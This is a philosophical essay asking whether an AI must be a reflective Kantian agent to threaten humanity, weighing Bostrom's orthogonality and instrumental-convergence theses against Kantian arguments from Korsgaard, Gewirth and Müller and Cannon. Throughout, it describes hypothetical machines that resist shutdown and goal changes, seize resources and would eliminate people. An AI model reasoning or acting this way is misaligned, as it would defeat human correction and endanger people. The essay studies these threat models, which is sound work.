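# Must a Dangerous AI Be a Reflective Rational Agent?

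## The risk argument and the Kantian challenge

The argument for existential risk from artificial intelligence is that people may one day build a machine much more intelligent than any human being, that they would probably be unable to control it, and that its intelligence would not guarantee that its goals were compatible with human survival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the standard statement of two of the ideas behind this argument in *The Superintelligent Will*.

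The Kantian challenge concerns the link between intelligence and goals. Philosophers who follow Immanuel Kant hold that an agent able to ask whether its own goals are worth pursuing is committed to valuing rational agents as such. If a machine had to be an agent of that kind before it could threaten humanity, then any machine capable of the threat would also have reason to leave people alone, which would weaken the risk argument.

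### The argument for existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent loss. Müller and Cannon (2021) note in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that writers also speak of catastrophic risk, a wider class that includes any very large and lasting damage, even if humanity would survive it. For example, an AI that knocked out a continent's power grid for a year might cause a catastrophe, but humanity would probably recover.

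The machine in the argument is a superintelligence. Müller and Cannon quote Bostrom's 2014 definition of this as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The definition leaves open how a superintelligence would be built and whether it would be conscious, but it requires breadth. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom said that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, was not a superintelligence because it was good at only one thing (and even at chess, he thought, it was not vastly better than the best humans). The worry about control goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

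Bostrom's 2003 paper also contains an early published version of the standard example, in which a superintelligence's sole goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible. Making paperclips is its final goal, which it pursues for its own sake. Acquiring steel, electricity and factories are instrumental goals, which it pursues only because they help it make paperclips, and it would drop any of them if it found a better way to do so. Bostrom imagines the machine turning first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, while resisting every attempt to change its goal. A well-meaning team could cause this by making a bad mistake in the design of the goal system.

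Bostrom's orthogonality thesis answers the natural objection that a machine clever enough to do all this would be clever enough to see that the goal is silly. According to the thesis, an agent of almost any intelligence, high or low, could in principle have "more or less any final goal". "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is final goals, Bostrom's claim is that almost every point on the graph describes a possible agent, including a highly intelligent one whose only final goal is to make paperclips.

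Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which Müller and Cannon call instrumental intelligence. A system that finds the most efficient way to make a trillion paperclips is intelligent in this sense, whether or not the goal is worth pursuing. The words "more or less" allow for some odd exceptions that don't affect the paperclip case. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

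The orthogonality thesis concerns only which agents are possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. It also does not imply any particular probability that the goal would be harmful. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for inferring probability from possibility and so overstating the chance of hostile AI. That criticism seems fair. Bostrom also wrote in 2012 that a machine with a simple, pointless goal would probably be technically easier to build than one that values human welfare, but this is a separate judgement about engineering that the orthogonality thesis does not support.

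A strange goal is not necessarily dangerous. A machine that wanted only a limited number of paperclips would harm nobody. The argument for danger depends on Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence. It holds that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, because some things help with almost any goal. A paperclip maximizer will make no more paperclips once someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stay running even if it places no value on its own existence. It will also make fewer paperclips if its programmers rewrite it to prefer staples, so it has a reason to protect its present goal. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. Better reasoning, better technology, and more matter and energy would also help it make paperclips.

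Giving the machine a modest goal might not avoid all this. Bostrom considers an agent that is to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could spend further resources checking repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. It would have a reason to continue as long as each check made success slightly more certain and no other action was worth more to it.

Human beings matter to such a machine because they might interfere with it and because they consist of matter it could use. But Bostrom's prediction is conditional. Cooperating with people may sometimes be the best way to get paperclips, and the machine would then cooperate until it expected more paperclips from a world without people. He also says the drive for resources would be weaker in an agent that has rivals of similar power or lacks the technology to turn raw matter into something useful, since such an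 agent may gain little from expanding. So the argument has most force for a superintelligence that nobody can oppose.

### Hume and Kant on what reason can do

The machine in this story never asks whether paperclips are worth making. Philosophers have long disputed whether reason can judge people's ends or only their choice of means. A new form of that dispute is whether a machine could be that intelligent and never ask this question, or ask it and carry on regardless.

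David Hume took the second view. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he argues that reason does only two things. It works out relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and it discovers what causes what. Neither moves anyone to act unless they already have a desire that it serves. For example, a merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts and go to market. Hume therefore concludes that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", where the passions include desires and emotions of all kinds.

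Hume allows that people call a desire unreasonable when it rests on a false belief that something exists, or when the person chooses means that will not produce the end. Even then, he says, the fault strictly lies in the belief. Someone who makes neither mistake is not open to rational criticism, however appalling the preference. It is "not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world" to a scratch on one's finger. An agent that preferred the destruction of the world to the loss of a paperclip would closely resemble Bostrom's machine.

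Hume accepts that learning about the world can change our desires, though summaries of his view sometimes suggest otherwise. He gives the example of wanting a fruit because he thinks it is delicious. If he is convinced that he is mistaken, his longing stops. In the same way, a paperclip maximizer would lose interest in a factory if it learned that the factory produced only staples. But if Hume is right, it could not discover any fact that would make it contrary to reason to want paperclips for their own sake.

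Kant gave reason a larger role. He agreed that rational agents must take suitable means to their ends. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, he also held that the supreme principle of morality, which he called the Categorical Imperative, is a principle of rationality that binds people whatever they desire. On his view, therefore, people who act immorally act irrationally, even if they are getting exactly what they want by the most efficient route.

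Kant's view of ends bears most directly on the paperclip case. In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics* (1797), he points out that others can force a person to do things that serve their purposes but cannot force that person to adopt those purposes. Having an end is a free act of the agent, not simply a product of nature. If adopting an end is an act, there can be rational requirements on which ends to adopt as well as on which means to use. Kant thinks there are such requirements, and that one of them is to make other people's happiness one's end.

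Kant's argument for this last step is that if no end were also a duty, every end would be valid only as a means to some other end, a categorical imperative would be impossible, and moral philosophy would collapse. A Humean can accept that consequence fairly easily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Kant does not seem to have been writing mainly for the moral sceptic, who doubts that there is any reason to be moral at all. A paperclip maximizer would be an extreme sceptic, so a Kantian who hopes to show that it too has reason to respect people needs premises that it could not dismiss.

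Kant also limits the claim by saying that the power to set oneself an end distinguishes humanity from "the brutes". Animals seek food and shelter, so on his view a creature can pursue things, and pursue them well, without setting itself an end in the sense that brings moral requirements with it.

If Hume is right, a machine programmed to make paperclips could learn everything there is to know and still have no rational ground for giving up that goal. Kant's view implies that a machine able to reflect on its ends would have such a ground, whatever goal its programmers had given it.

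### The dilemma and Mulgan's reply

Müller and Cannon argue that the risk argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. They conclude that an AI is either too narrow to threaten humanity or reflective enough to become moral, and this dilemma turns the Kantian view into a challenge to the risk argument.

If the paperclip machine only ever considers the settings of one wire-bending tool, it may be the best in the world at choosing them and nobody need fear it. To become dangerous, it has to take account of power stations, bank accounts and people who might switch it off, and work out how each affects the supply of paperclips. But a system that can think about all that can presumably also think about its own goal and ask why paperclips matter, and then it begins to look like the sort of agent Kant was writing about. The Kantian challenge relies heavily on that presumption and on two further steps,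 from asking the question to giving up the goal, and from giving up the goal to behaving morally.

Even if every step held, AI could still do great harm. Müller and Cannon accept that a highly capable system with only instrumental intelligence could cause very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, and that this may be a catastrophic risk. But they deny that there is yet a sound argument from superintelligence to existential risk.

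The obvious reply is that a machine need not be a Kantian agent to be dangerous. Bostrom and the researcher Stuart Armstrong both defend versions of this reply, and the philosopher Tim Mulgan (2015) gives a particularly short one in *What might superintelligences value?*, an essay on Oxford University Press's blog. Mulgan observes that Hume's view prevails in popular debate about superintelligence, which he thinks is reasonable given how varied artificial minds could be. Even if the Kantians are right that rational agents would come to share the same values, he argues, this would cover only "rational agents with conscious goals, plans, values". A "myopic machine" might have no such sophistication and yet be "superefficient" at manipulating its environment to achieve its goal. It would be a mere optimizer that never asks whether its goal is worth having.

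Mulgan asserts that such a machine is possible without arguing for it. Someone who accepts the dilemma will answer that a truly myopic machine would not be superefficient at anything large enough to matter, because it would never notice the power stations. Settling this would require knowing how much of rational agency is needed to manipulate a whole world rather than a chessboard or a wire-bending tool, and the essay is too short to address that question.

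Mulgan argues that anyone who wants to build a reliably friendly superintelligence should still care a good deal about whether Kant is right. A machine can reliably benefit creatures like us, he says, only if it understands from the inside what it is like to have goals that can fail and experiences that can hurt. It would therefore have to be a rational agent, and if Kant is right, its values would converge with those of other rational agents, though those values might not be good for humans. Every rational agent wants knowledge, and a superintelligence seeking it might discover a God or a cosmic purpose to which people are irrelevant, and then reluctantly set them aside. Humanity could then end up worse off for having tried to build a friendly machine.

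This is a looser idea of convergence than Kant's own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant thought each person deserves equal respect because of the self-governing reason in that person. Human beings have that reason whether or not some cosmic purpose includes them. So Mulgan's worry is an objection to the view that superintelligences would agree on something and that it would therefore suit us. It is a weaker objection to the narrower claim, here called Kantian convergence, that sufficiently reflective rational agents would come to accept the same basic moral principle. Still, showing that a machine would change its goals after reflection does not show that it would be safe for humans.

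The disagreement between the dilemma and Mulgan's reply is about whether the capacities an AI needs to threaten humanity include those it needs for the Kantian argument to apply to it. To threaten humanity, an AI certainly needs skill at planning and very likely needs a wide view of the world. The Kantian argument applies only to agents with reflective agency, which is the capacity to step back from one's motives and ends, ask whether they give one reason to act, and act on the answer. If nothing could be dangerous without reflective agency, then the Kantian argument applies to every AI worth fearing, and the remaining question is whether that argument is sound. If an AI could be dangerous without reflective agency, then an optimizer that lacks it might destroy humanity even if Kant was right about ethics.

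## The kind of agent the Kantian argument is about

Kantians disagree about what an agent must be able to do before their argument applies to it. Christine Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, restates a well-known version that starts from an agent able to ask whether its own desires are reasons to act. Alan Gewirth reached a similar conclusion in 1978, but started from an agent that acts for a purpose, as a paperclip maximizer seems to do. If Gewirth's argument works, it will be hard to design a dangerous machine that it doesn't apply to. Korsgaard's argument leaves out many more agents, probably including the paperclip maximizer.

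### Korsgaard's argument

In outline, Korsgaard argues that a rational being cannot decide to pursue an end without taking it to be good. But most of our ends are just things we happen to want, with no value in themselves. We must therefore be treating our own choice as what makes them worth pursuing, and so attributing a basic kind of value to ourselves. Specifically, we value our "humanity", by which she means the capacity to determine one's ends through rational choice. That definition doesn't restrict humanity to our species, so a machine could in principle have it.

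Korsgaard's book *The Sources of Normativity* gives a longer version of the argument, which starts from a difference between animals and people. An animal attends to the world and goes after what it wants. People can also attend to the wanting itself, which gives them some distance from the desire and lets them ask whether it gives them a reason to act. In Korsgaard's example, an antelope about to be attacked by a lion knows to run, but she doesn't know that she has a reason to run. A person in the same field could know both, but once she asked whether she had a reason, she would need an answer. Korsgaard thinks that a desire alone cannot settle what to do for someone who is still asking whether to act on it.

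This opening step requires distance from one's motives and a demand for reasons. Unlike the antelope, the paperclip maximizer represents its own goal. It must do so to foresee that reprogramming would mean fewer paperclips and to take precautions. But as people usually describe the machine, it has no distance from its motives. It treats its goal as one more fact that helps predict how many paperclips there will be, and it takes the action with the highest expected number without needing to settle whether paperclips are worth making.

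A system that can observe its own motives may not have to pass judgement on them. In *Universality and the Reflective Self*, a commentary printed in Korsgaard's book, Thomas Nagel (1996) asks why the reflective self has to decide anything, when it could passively observe what the unreflective self believes and does. He also asks why it must decide on the basis of reasons, which imply something general or law-like. Korsgaard's account of deliberation suggests a reply to the first question. Seen from outside, a person's strongest desire may simply win. To the person deliberating, however, it is as if something over and above the desires chooses which one to act on. That seems a fair description of what deliberating is like for people, but it gives little reason to think that every system with a model of its own motives must deliberate in the same way. A chess program could print an accurate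 account of why it ranks a move highest, then play that move without deliberating about whether to.

An agent that does demand reasons will find them hard to secure. Korsgaard imagines a lawyer whose late client left his money to medical research. The lawyer finds a more recent, valid will among his papers that leaves everything to a worthless nephew, who will spend it on beer and comic books. She could easily suppress this will, but she notices that she disapproves of doing so. She has read Hume, and believes that she disapproves of unjust acts only because such acts usually do harm. This one would do good, so she sets the feeling aside and considers doing whatever is most useful. But she can then ask why usefulness should move her, since the inclination to be useful is also just something she finds in herself. She can question any answer she gives in the same way.

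Some philosophers would stop this regress by saying that certain facts simply are reasons. Korsgaard rejects that answer because she thinks it rules out further questions without answering them. She thinks the agent has to supply the stopping point. Following Kant, she argues that a free will must act on some law, that nothing outside the will can impose one, and that the will must therefore choose a law for itself. She admits that this falls well short of morality. A person could adopt the law of acting on whatever desire is strongest at the moment, or the law of serving their own lifelong interests. Only someone who acts on principles that all rational beings could agree to act on together has adopted the moral law. For this reason, Korsgaard uses "categorical imperative" more narrowly than Kant does, to mean only the requirement to act on a law.

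Which law a person adopts depends on what Korsgaard calls their practical identity, a description under which they value themselves and find their life worth living and their actions worth undertaking. Someone may be a mother, a Catholic and a psychiatrist. Each of these identities gives her reasons to act, and also obligations, because some actions are incompatible with it. Betraying her patients' confidences, for example, is incompatible with being a psychiatrist. If she violated the identities that matter most to her, she could no longer think of herself as the person she values being. In a later book, *Self-Constitution*, Korsgaard develops this into the view that people make themselves into unified agents by acting on principles, and would otherwise be collections of competing impulses. This is a form of constitutivism, the view that some norms bind every agent because following them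 is part of what it is to act.

The paperclip maximizer has no practical identity in this sense. It knows which computers it runs on, but it doesn't value itself under any description, and it would accept its own destruction if its replacement would make more paperclips. It also has no competing impulses to unify, because its designers gave it a single goal. Someone might object that "maker of paperclips" is its practical identity and that its law is to do whatever makes the most paperclips.

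A human paperclip maker might come to doubt that paperclips are worth the trouble, and she could then give up the trade. The machine never has that doubt, so its goal isn't an identity that it endorses. Even an agent that did endorse the goal would not yet have a reason to respect anybody, because Korsgaard's argument up to this point leaves open which identity to adopt, as she accepts.

She closes the gap by asking why any particular identity gives someone reasons. She answers that people need some practical identity to have reasons at all. This need comes from being a reflective creature, and a Catholic and an atheist both have it. Anyone who treats a particular identity as a source of reasons must therefore, on further reflection, treat being a reflective creature as a source of reasons too. Otherwise they would have no reasons for anything and, since they need reasons to act, could not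 act. She concludes that people must value their own humanity.

Readers have objected that a condition of all value need not itself be valuable, just as the soil that every rose depends on need not be beautiful. Korsgaard now replies that valuing a person normally means treating what they choose or care about as worth having. Someone who treats her own projects as important only because they are hers is therefore already valuing herself.

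This reply suits a person who takes up the cello and thinks her practice matters because the cello matters to her. It doesn't suit the paperclip maximizer, whose utility function counts paperclips and not satisfied wishes. The machine would agree to stop wanting paperclips if a powerful rival offered to build a trillion of them in return and no better deal was available. It pursues its end very effectively, but it doesn't treat its choice as what makes the end good, so it hasn't implicitly valued itself as the chooser. A reflective agent could also resist the argument if she believes that knowledge or beauty is valuable in itself. She can question her motives for years and still locate the value in the object. To persuade her, Korsgaard would first have to win a long-standing dispute about whether values exist independently of the beings who value things.

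### From one's own humanity to everyone's

The main objection to the next step is that even if an agent values its own humanity, consistency doesn't require it to value anyone else's. The agent must admit that other people's humanity gives them reasons, just as its own gives it reasons, but it doesn't have to act on theirs. Two chess players can each admit that the other has an equally good reason to win and still try to win themselves.

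Korsgaard accepts that consistency alone is not enough, but replies that reasons are public. She draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a language that was in principle impossible to share. A word has a meaning only if a speaker can use it wrongly, and in a wholly private language whatever seemed right to the speaker would be right. She argues that a person can likewise fail to follow a reason, and that if I can bind myself by a reason, it must be possible for others to bind me in the same way.

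She thinks this happens constantly in ordinary life. If someone calls your name in the street, you can walk on, but then you are ignoring them, and you will probably want to give them a reason, such as being late for an appointment. Or suppose you are tormenting a stranger, who asks you to imagine being treated the same way. In the stranger's place, you would think your tormentor had an obligation to stop, simply because you are a person, and the stranger is a person too.

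An egoist can answer that this only describes how susceptible people are to pressure from one another. Korsgaard responds that to escape the argument you would have to hear the stranger's words as mere noise, which is impossible in a language you know. But it seems possible to understand words and still treat them only as evidence, as a poker player may treat everything an opponent says as evidence about the cards. The paperclip maximizer could always listen to people this way. It would understand that a man shouting "stop" wants it to stop, and infer that he may soon reach for the switch. Korsgaard may be right that no human being could live entirely in this way. Her argument would then apply to agents that exchange reasons with others, but not to an agent that only predicts what others will do.

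The argument may protect many more beings than it binds. Korsgaard now argues that we must value all sentient animals as ends in themselves, although she thinks human beings are the only animals that can do right or wrong. The risk argument depends mainly on which agents have the obligation, because a machine without it could be a threat however much humanity deserved its respect.

### Gewirth's argument from purposive action

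Gewirth's conclusion is a relative of the Golden Rule that he calls the Principle of Generic Consistency. It tells agents to act in accordance with the rights of others to freedom and well-being as well as their own. András Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, proposes to use it as a guarantee that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would pose no existential threat. Following a summary by Deryck Beyleveld, he gives the main steps roughly as follows:

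- I do something voluntarily for some purpose.
- I regard that purpose as good, at least by my own definition of "good".
- I need freedom and well-being in order to act for any purpose, so I must regard them as necessary goods.
- I have a right to my freedom and well-being, even if perhaps nobody else does.
- Other agents with purposes have the same right to theirs.

The argument's premises include no particular moral belief or practical identity. Kornai points out that the argument would hold whatever the machine's utility function was, and he compares it to a theorem of geometry. No machine can square the circle with ruler and compass, however clever or motivated it is, and he hopes to show that an AGI likewise cannot deny the rights of others without contradicting itself.

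That requires the argument to be sound, which many philosophers doubt. Gewirth's full version takes 380 pages, so Kornai wants researchers to translate it into a formal proof that a computer could check. This would be a large project. He reports that translating the proof of one long theorem about finite groups took 15 people six years, with many of them working part-time. Even a flawless proof might not protect people, because a machine could accept the principle but fail to recognize human beings as agents, just as most people who poison termites don't consider the termites' purposes.

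More of Gewirth's argument than of Korsgaard's applies to the paperclip maximizer. It acts for a purpose, and it regards paperclips as good in the thin sense that it ranks outcomes by how many they contain. It also needs something like freedom and well-being, which Kornai notes resemble the instrumental goals in Bostrom's account. The argument is harder to apply when it reaches the claim to a right. The machine must think "I need electricity" in order to plan, but it doesn't need to think "You ought not to cut off my electricity", since it can predict who might cut the cable and put a guard there. Gewirth's careful answers to people who deny that anyone has such rights may work against a person who already thinks about what others ought to do. But the machine has never considered whether it has a right, so it hasn't denied having one, and it isn't obvious what would force it to consider the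 question.

The paperclip maximizer may fall outside the argument even earlier, at the word "voluntarily". Kornai writes that something which performs the same steps as an agent, but without a voluntarily selected goal, is an instrument. He says the same of a system whose compulsions are too strong for it to override, and holds its creator responsible for what it does. The paperclip maximizer did not select its goal and would never override it, so by this standard it is an instrument, and Gewirth's argument does not apply to it. Elsewhere, however, Kornai says that any machine capable of nondeterministic computation, in which the rules allow more than one next step, has the essential features of agency. By that standard the paperclip maximizer could easily qualify as an agent. The two standards classify the same machine differently, and it is hard to see why an agent that meets only the weaker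 one would have to claim any rights.

Kornai is also unsure that an AGI would need the capacity to reason that Gewirth takes for granted. He thinks anything incapable of abstract reasoning is unlikely to pose a serious threat to people. But by abstract reasoning he means using an internal model to make useful predictions about the consequences of actions, which he thinks the chess program Rybka can do. Following a long philosophical argument about rights requires much more. Kornai gives the example of Attila the Hun, who was dangerous but would probably have struggled to follow such an argument.

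### Kant on the most rational being

Kant appears to allow for an agent that reasons superbly and has no inkling of morality. The passage is in a footnote in *Religion within the Limits of Reason Alone* (1793) to his account of human nature, which he divides into three "predispositions". A predisposition is generally a source of motivation for choices and is not itself a conscious choice, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immanuel Kant* article on radical evil.

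The predisposition to animality covers self-preservation, sex, care of offspring and the desire for company, none of which requires reason. The predisposition to humanity requires reason, because it leads people to judge how happy they are by comparing themselves with others, but here reason serves other incentives. The predisposition to personality is the capacity to respect the moral law as a sufficient motive in itself. Kant says only this predisposition is rooted in reason that is "practical of itself", meaning it can move the will without help from a desire.

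"Humanity" in this passage therefore means much less than Korsgaard means by it. She takes her definition from other works by Kant, where humanity is the capacity to set ends. In one of them, as she notes, Kant also writes that only morality makes it possible for a rational being to be an end in itself. In the passage from *Religion*, he does not claim that every being with the predisposition to humanity has the capacity from which her argument starts.

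In the footnote, Kant explains that he lists personality separately because having reason does not guarantee that a being's reason can determine its will merely by presenting its principles as fit to be universal laws. "The most rational mortal being in the world" might still need incentives that come from objects of desire. It might reflect as rationally as possible on the greatest sum of what it wants, and on how to get it, "without ever suspecting the possibility" of an unconditional moral law. Kant adds that if the law were not given to us from within, no reasoning would let us produce it or win our will over to it.

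A Kantian who accepts this concedes a great deal to Bostrom. The being in the footnote not only finds means to its ends but also weighs its desires against each other and works out which combination will satisfy it most, so it can presumably drop a lesser goal that gets in the way of the others. On Kant's account, it could do all this without any awareness of morality. His remark about reasoning also counts against the hope that a machine would discover the moral law once it became clever enough. If it lacked the capacity for personality at the start, more intelligence of the same kind would not supply it.

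Another footnote suggests how Kant would judge such an agent. He uses *a* to stand for moral goodness and says that its absence can be either 0, a mere lack, or −*a*, a real opposition to the good. In human beings the moral law is itself a motive, so a person who goes against it must have adopted a contrary motive, which is evil. If the law were not a motive for us, failing to follow it would count only as 0. A paperclip maximizer that destroyed humanity would presumably also count as 0, and it would be as mistaken to call it wicked as to call an earthquake wicked.

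Kant concedes only that we cannot see how to infer personality from the possession of reason, which is weaker than saying that a purely calculating superintelligence could exist. He also thinks that all three predispositions necessarily belong to human nature, so no human being can use the footnote as an excuse.

A follower of Korsgaard can accept the footnote without giving up her argument. The being that Kant describes assumes that its desires count and asks only how to satisfy them, whereas her argument starts when an agent asks whether a desire is a reason at all. Kant says that we learn only from the moral law that our will is independent of all other incentives, so his calculating being would not know that it was free to refuse them. Her argument doesn't apply to this being, so the being is not a counterexample. But a defender who replies this way can no longer assume that a machine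 has the relevant kind of agency just because it reasons extremely well, even if it weighs some of its goals against others.

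## The charge that the risk argument uses two meanings of intelligence

In a footnote, Kant describes a being that reasons as well as any mortal about how to satisfy its desires but never suspects that there might be a moral law. Bostrom would count it as highly intelligent, since he measures intelligence by skill at finding means to ends. Müller and Cannon think the risk argument uses "intelligence" in this sense in one premise and in a richer sense in the other. If they are right, the argument fails as it stands, whether or not Kant was right about ethics.

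### The argument with and without subscripts

Müller and Cannon reconstruct the standard argument like this:

- Premise 1 (the singularity claim): There is a realistic prospect of superintelligent AI, and people would be unable to control it.
- Premise 2 (the orthogonality thesis): An agent with any level of intelligence can have any goals.
- Conclusion: Superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

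The first premise gets its name from "the singularity", a common term for the moment when superintelligent AI arrives. People usually support this premise with Good's idea of machines that design even better machines. Under the second premise, such a machine might have a goal that leads to human extinction, by design or as a side effect.

This seems a fair summary of what many people believe. Olle Häggström, a mathematician, defends the risk argument against the charge in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), but he accepts that this version captures an important part of how many researchers think. The summary leaves out instrumental convergence, which explains why many different goals would lead a machine to seek power, though Müller and Cannon discuss it later in their paper. "Any goals" is also a little stronger than Bostrom's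 "more or less any final goal". Müller and Cannon take his qualification to exclude paradoxical goals but not immoral ones.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true "under the right interpretation", but that the right interpretation is different for each. They mark the difference with subscripts, *g* for general intelligence and *i* for instrumental intelligence:

- Premise 1*: There is a realistic prospect of $\text{superintelligent}_g$ AI, and people would be unable to control it.
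- Premise 2*: An agent with any level of $\text{intelligence}_i$ can have any goals.
- Conclusion*: $\text{Superintelligent}_{g,i}$ AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. The risk argument is invalid because it uses "intelligence" in two senses. Similarly, "Every bank lends money" and "The river has a muddy bank" don't imply that something muddy lends money, because "bank" has a different meaning in each sentence.

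General intelligence plausibly includes instrumental intelligence, so the two meanings are related, unlike the two meanings of "bank". Müller and Cannon argue that, even so, what is true of instrumental intelligence carries over only to the instrumental part of general intelligence. Suppose that any level of skill at arithmetic can go with ignorance of any language. An accountant in Paris must be good at arithmetic, but it doesn't follow that she could do her job without knowing French, because the job requires other skills too. Similarly, the instrumental part of a general intelligence might be compatible with any goals, while another part, such as the ability to reflect on goals, restricted them.

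A defender could close the gap by adding that nothing else in general intelligence restricts an agent's goals. That would extend the orthogonality thesis to general intelligence, which is what Müller and Cannon doubt.

### The evidence for two meanings

There is strong evidence that the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence. Bostrom defines intelligence as instrumental reasoning when he introduces the thesis, and adds that a search for the best plans can serve any goal. Müller and Cannon show that this is the normal usage in AI research. Legg and Hutter, who drew on more than 70 definitions, settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, counts an entity as intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve what it wants.

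Behind these definitions is the theory of expected utility. The agent has a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. For each action *a*, it multiplies the utility of every possible outcome *o* by the probability of that outcome, and adds up the results:

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

An expected-utility maximizer multiplies the utility of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, adds the results, and takes the action with the highest total. Suppose a paperclip maximizer counts each paperclip as one unit of utility and can build one of two factories. The first has a 90% chance of producing 1,000 paperclips and otherwise produces none, so its expected utility is 900. The second has a 50% chance of producing 2,000 and otherwise produces none, so its expected utility is 1,000, and the machine builds the second. A more intelligent machine would estimate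 the probabilities better and think of more factories. The calculation never requires the machine to evaluate whether paperclips should have the utility it assigns them.

Müller and Cannon also cite AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that learns about its environment and maximizes whatever reward its designers have specified. Fox and Shulman used AIXI in 2010 to argue that superintelligence does not imply benevolence, and they noted that the model does not allow the agent to revise its reward function. But rational choice in general does not require this restriction. Müller and Cannon quote O. B. Vassend's remark that nothing in the formal theory prevents an agent from updating its utilities instead of its probabilities. The remark implies that a paperclip maximizer could change its goal, but it doesn't show that the maximizer would have a reason to do so.

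Their evidence for the other meaning is weaker. Because Bostrom defines superintelligence by comparison with human cognitive performance, they infer that the singularity claim assumes the same kind of intelligence humans have, but more of it. But his definition concerns only how well a machine performs. A machine could outperform people in every domain without thinking the way people do, just as a pocket calculator does at long division.

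Bostrom's definition helps Müller and Cannon because it covers virtually all domains of interest, and ethics is presumably one of them. Häggström accepts that a superintelligence would have to be capable of ethical reasoning far beyond the human level. So the definition seems to guarantee a machine that can reason very well about whether a goal is worth having, but it doesn't guarantee that the machine will ask this about its own goal or that the answer will matter to it.

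### Using one meaning in both premises

If the problem is that the argument uses two meanings of intelligence, the natural remedy is to choose one and use it in both premises. Müller and Cannon try this with each meaning, and summarize the difficulty in a small table showing which kind of intelligence fits which claim. The question marks in the table are theirs.

| | Orthogonality | Existential risk |
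|---|---|---|
| Instrumental intelligence | Consistent | Inconsistent? |
| General intelligence | Inconsistent? | Consistent |

To rescue the argument, a defender has to show that one of the two doubtful combinations is consistent after all.

Suppose first that "intelligence" always means general intelligence. Müller and Cannon ask what would then stop a superintelligence from reflecting on its goals or developing an ethics. People often reflect on their goals, for example when two of them conflict and they have to decide which matters more. Someone whose parents had raised her to care only about paperclips could think about that goal and give it up. An intellect that greatly exceeds ours could presumably do the same. They list four ways in which it might nevertheless keep a bad goal:

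1. It is unable to reflect on its goals.
2. It is able to reflect on them but does not.
3. It reflects on them but never revises them.
4. It reflects on them and revises them but does not act on the revised goals.

Müller and Cannon answer all four by pointing out that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. This refutes the view that no intelligent agent could do so. But the orthogonality thesis is only the claim that a highly intelligent agent with a bad goal is possible, and examples of people who gave up their goals can't show that such an agent is impossible. Some people also reflect at length on a terrible goal and keep it. Müller and Cannon make a stronger point when they say that orthogonality would need "very substantial new arguments" to cover general intelligence, because Bostrom's reason for it, that planning can serve any goal, concerns only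 instrumental intelligence.

Häggström agrees with them about two of the four ways. An AI that could not reflect on its goals would not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. He also thinks an AI cannot revise its goals without acting on the new ones, because its goals are by definition whatever it acts to achieve. On this definition, a smoker who resolves to quit and then lights another cigarette never revised his goal, though he looks like a human example of the fourth way. Häggström regards it as an open question how often a superintelligence would reflect on its final goal. His defence rests mainly on the third way, since he thinks a machine that did reflect would rarely find a reason to change its goal.

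Müller and Cannon say that the orthogonality thesis denies that intelligence has any relation to the ability to reflect on goals. Claiming such a relation is much weaker than claiming that more intelligent beings are automatically more virtuous, which they don't claim and which they attribute, with some hesitation, to Kant. They presented their paper on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI write. In the discussion there, Müller, posting as VCM, said that on their interpretation the thesis implies that an agent cannot even consider whether a world with a lot of pleasure is better than one with a lot of pain.

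That is probably a misreading of Bostrom. Leonard Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that the thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and still want only paperclips. If Dung is right, then to refute the thesis Müller and Cannon would have to show that a general intelligence would change its goals after reflecting on them, not just that it could reflect on them.

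If "intelligence" instead always means instrumental intelligence, the orthogonality thesis stands, but the singularity claim becomes doubtful. Müller and Cannon grant that an instrumental superintelligence is possible and that highly capable instrumental AI could do very great damage, but they doubt that it could threaten humanity's existence. Programs such as AlphaGo and AlphaZero already play their games far better than any person without endangering anyone. A chess program has no information about the world beyond its 64 squares. To become an existential risk, it would have to go beyond its frame, the range of facts and options that it treats as relevant.

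Steve Omohundro, one of the originators of the idea of instrumental convergence, described a chess computer that is told to maximize its performance. It realizes that it would play better with more computing power, a secure supply of electricity and a guarantee of its own survival, and it might conclude that killing everyone is the safest way to get them. Müller and Cannon reply that the computer is dangerous only because it can move from a narrow frame to a wider one. They regard this ability as a mark of general intelligence, and liken it to the work of an army's general rather than a foot soldier's. They ask why a computer that can realize that electricity is relevant to chess would not also realize that reflecting on its goals is relevant.

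In the paper, "general intelligence" therefore covers both taking a wide view and judging one's own goals. It isn't obvious that the first requires the second. Legg and Hutter's definition, which the paper classifies as instrumental, already requires success in a wide range of environments. A machine that met it would take into account far more than a chessboard and still take its goal as given. If such a machine is possible, the risk argument can use the same meaning of "intelligence" in both premises.

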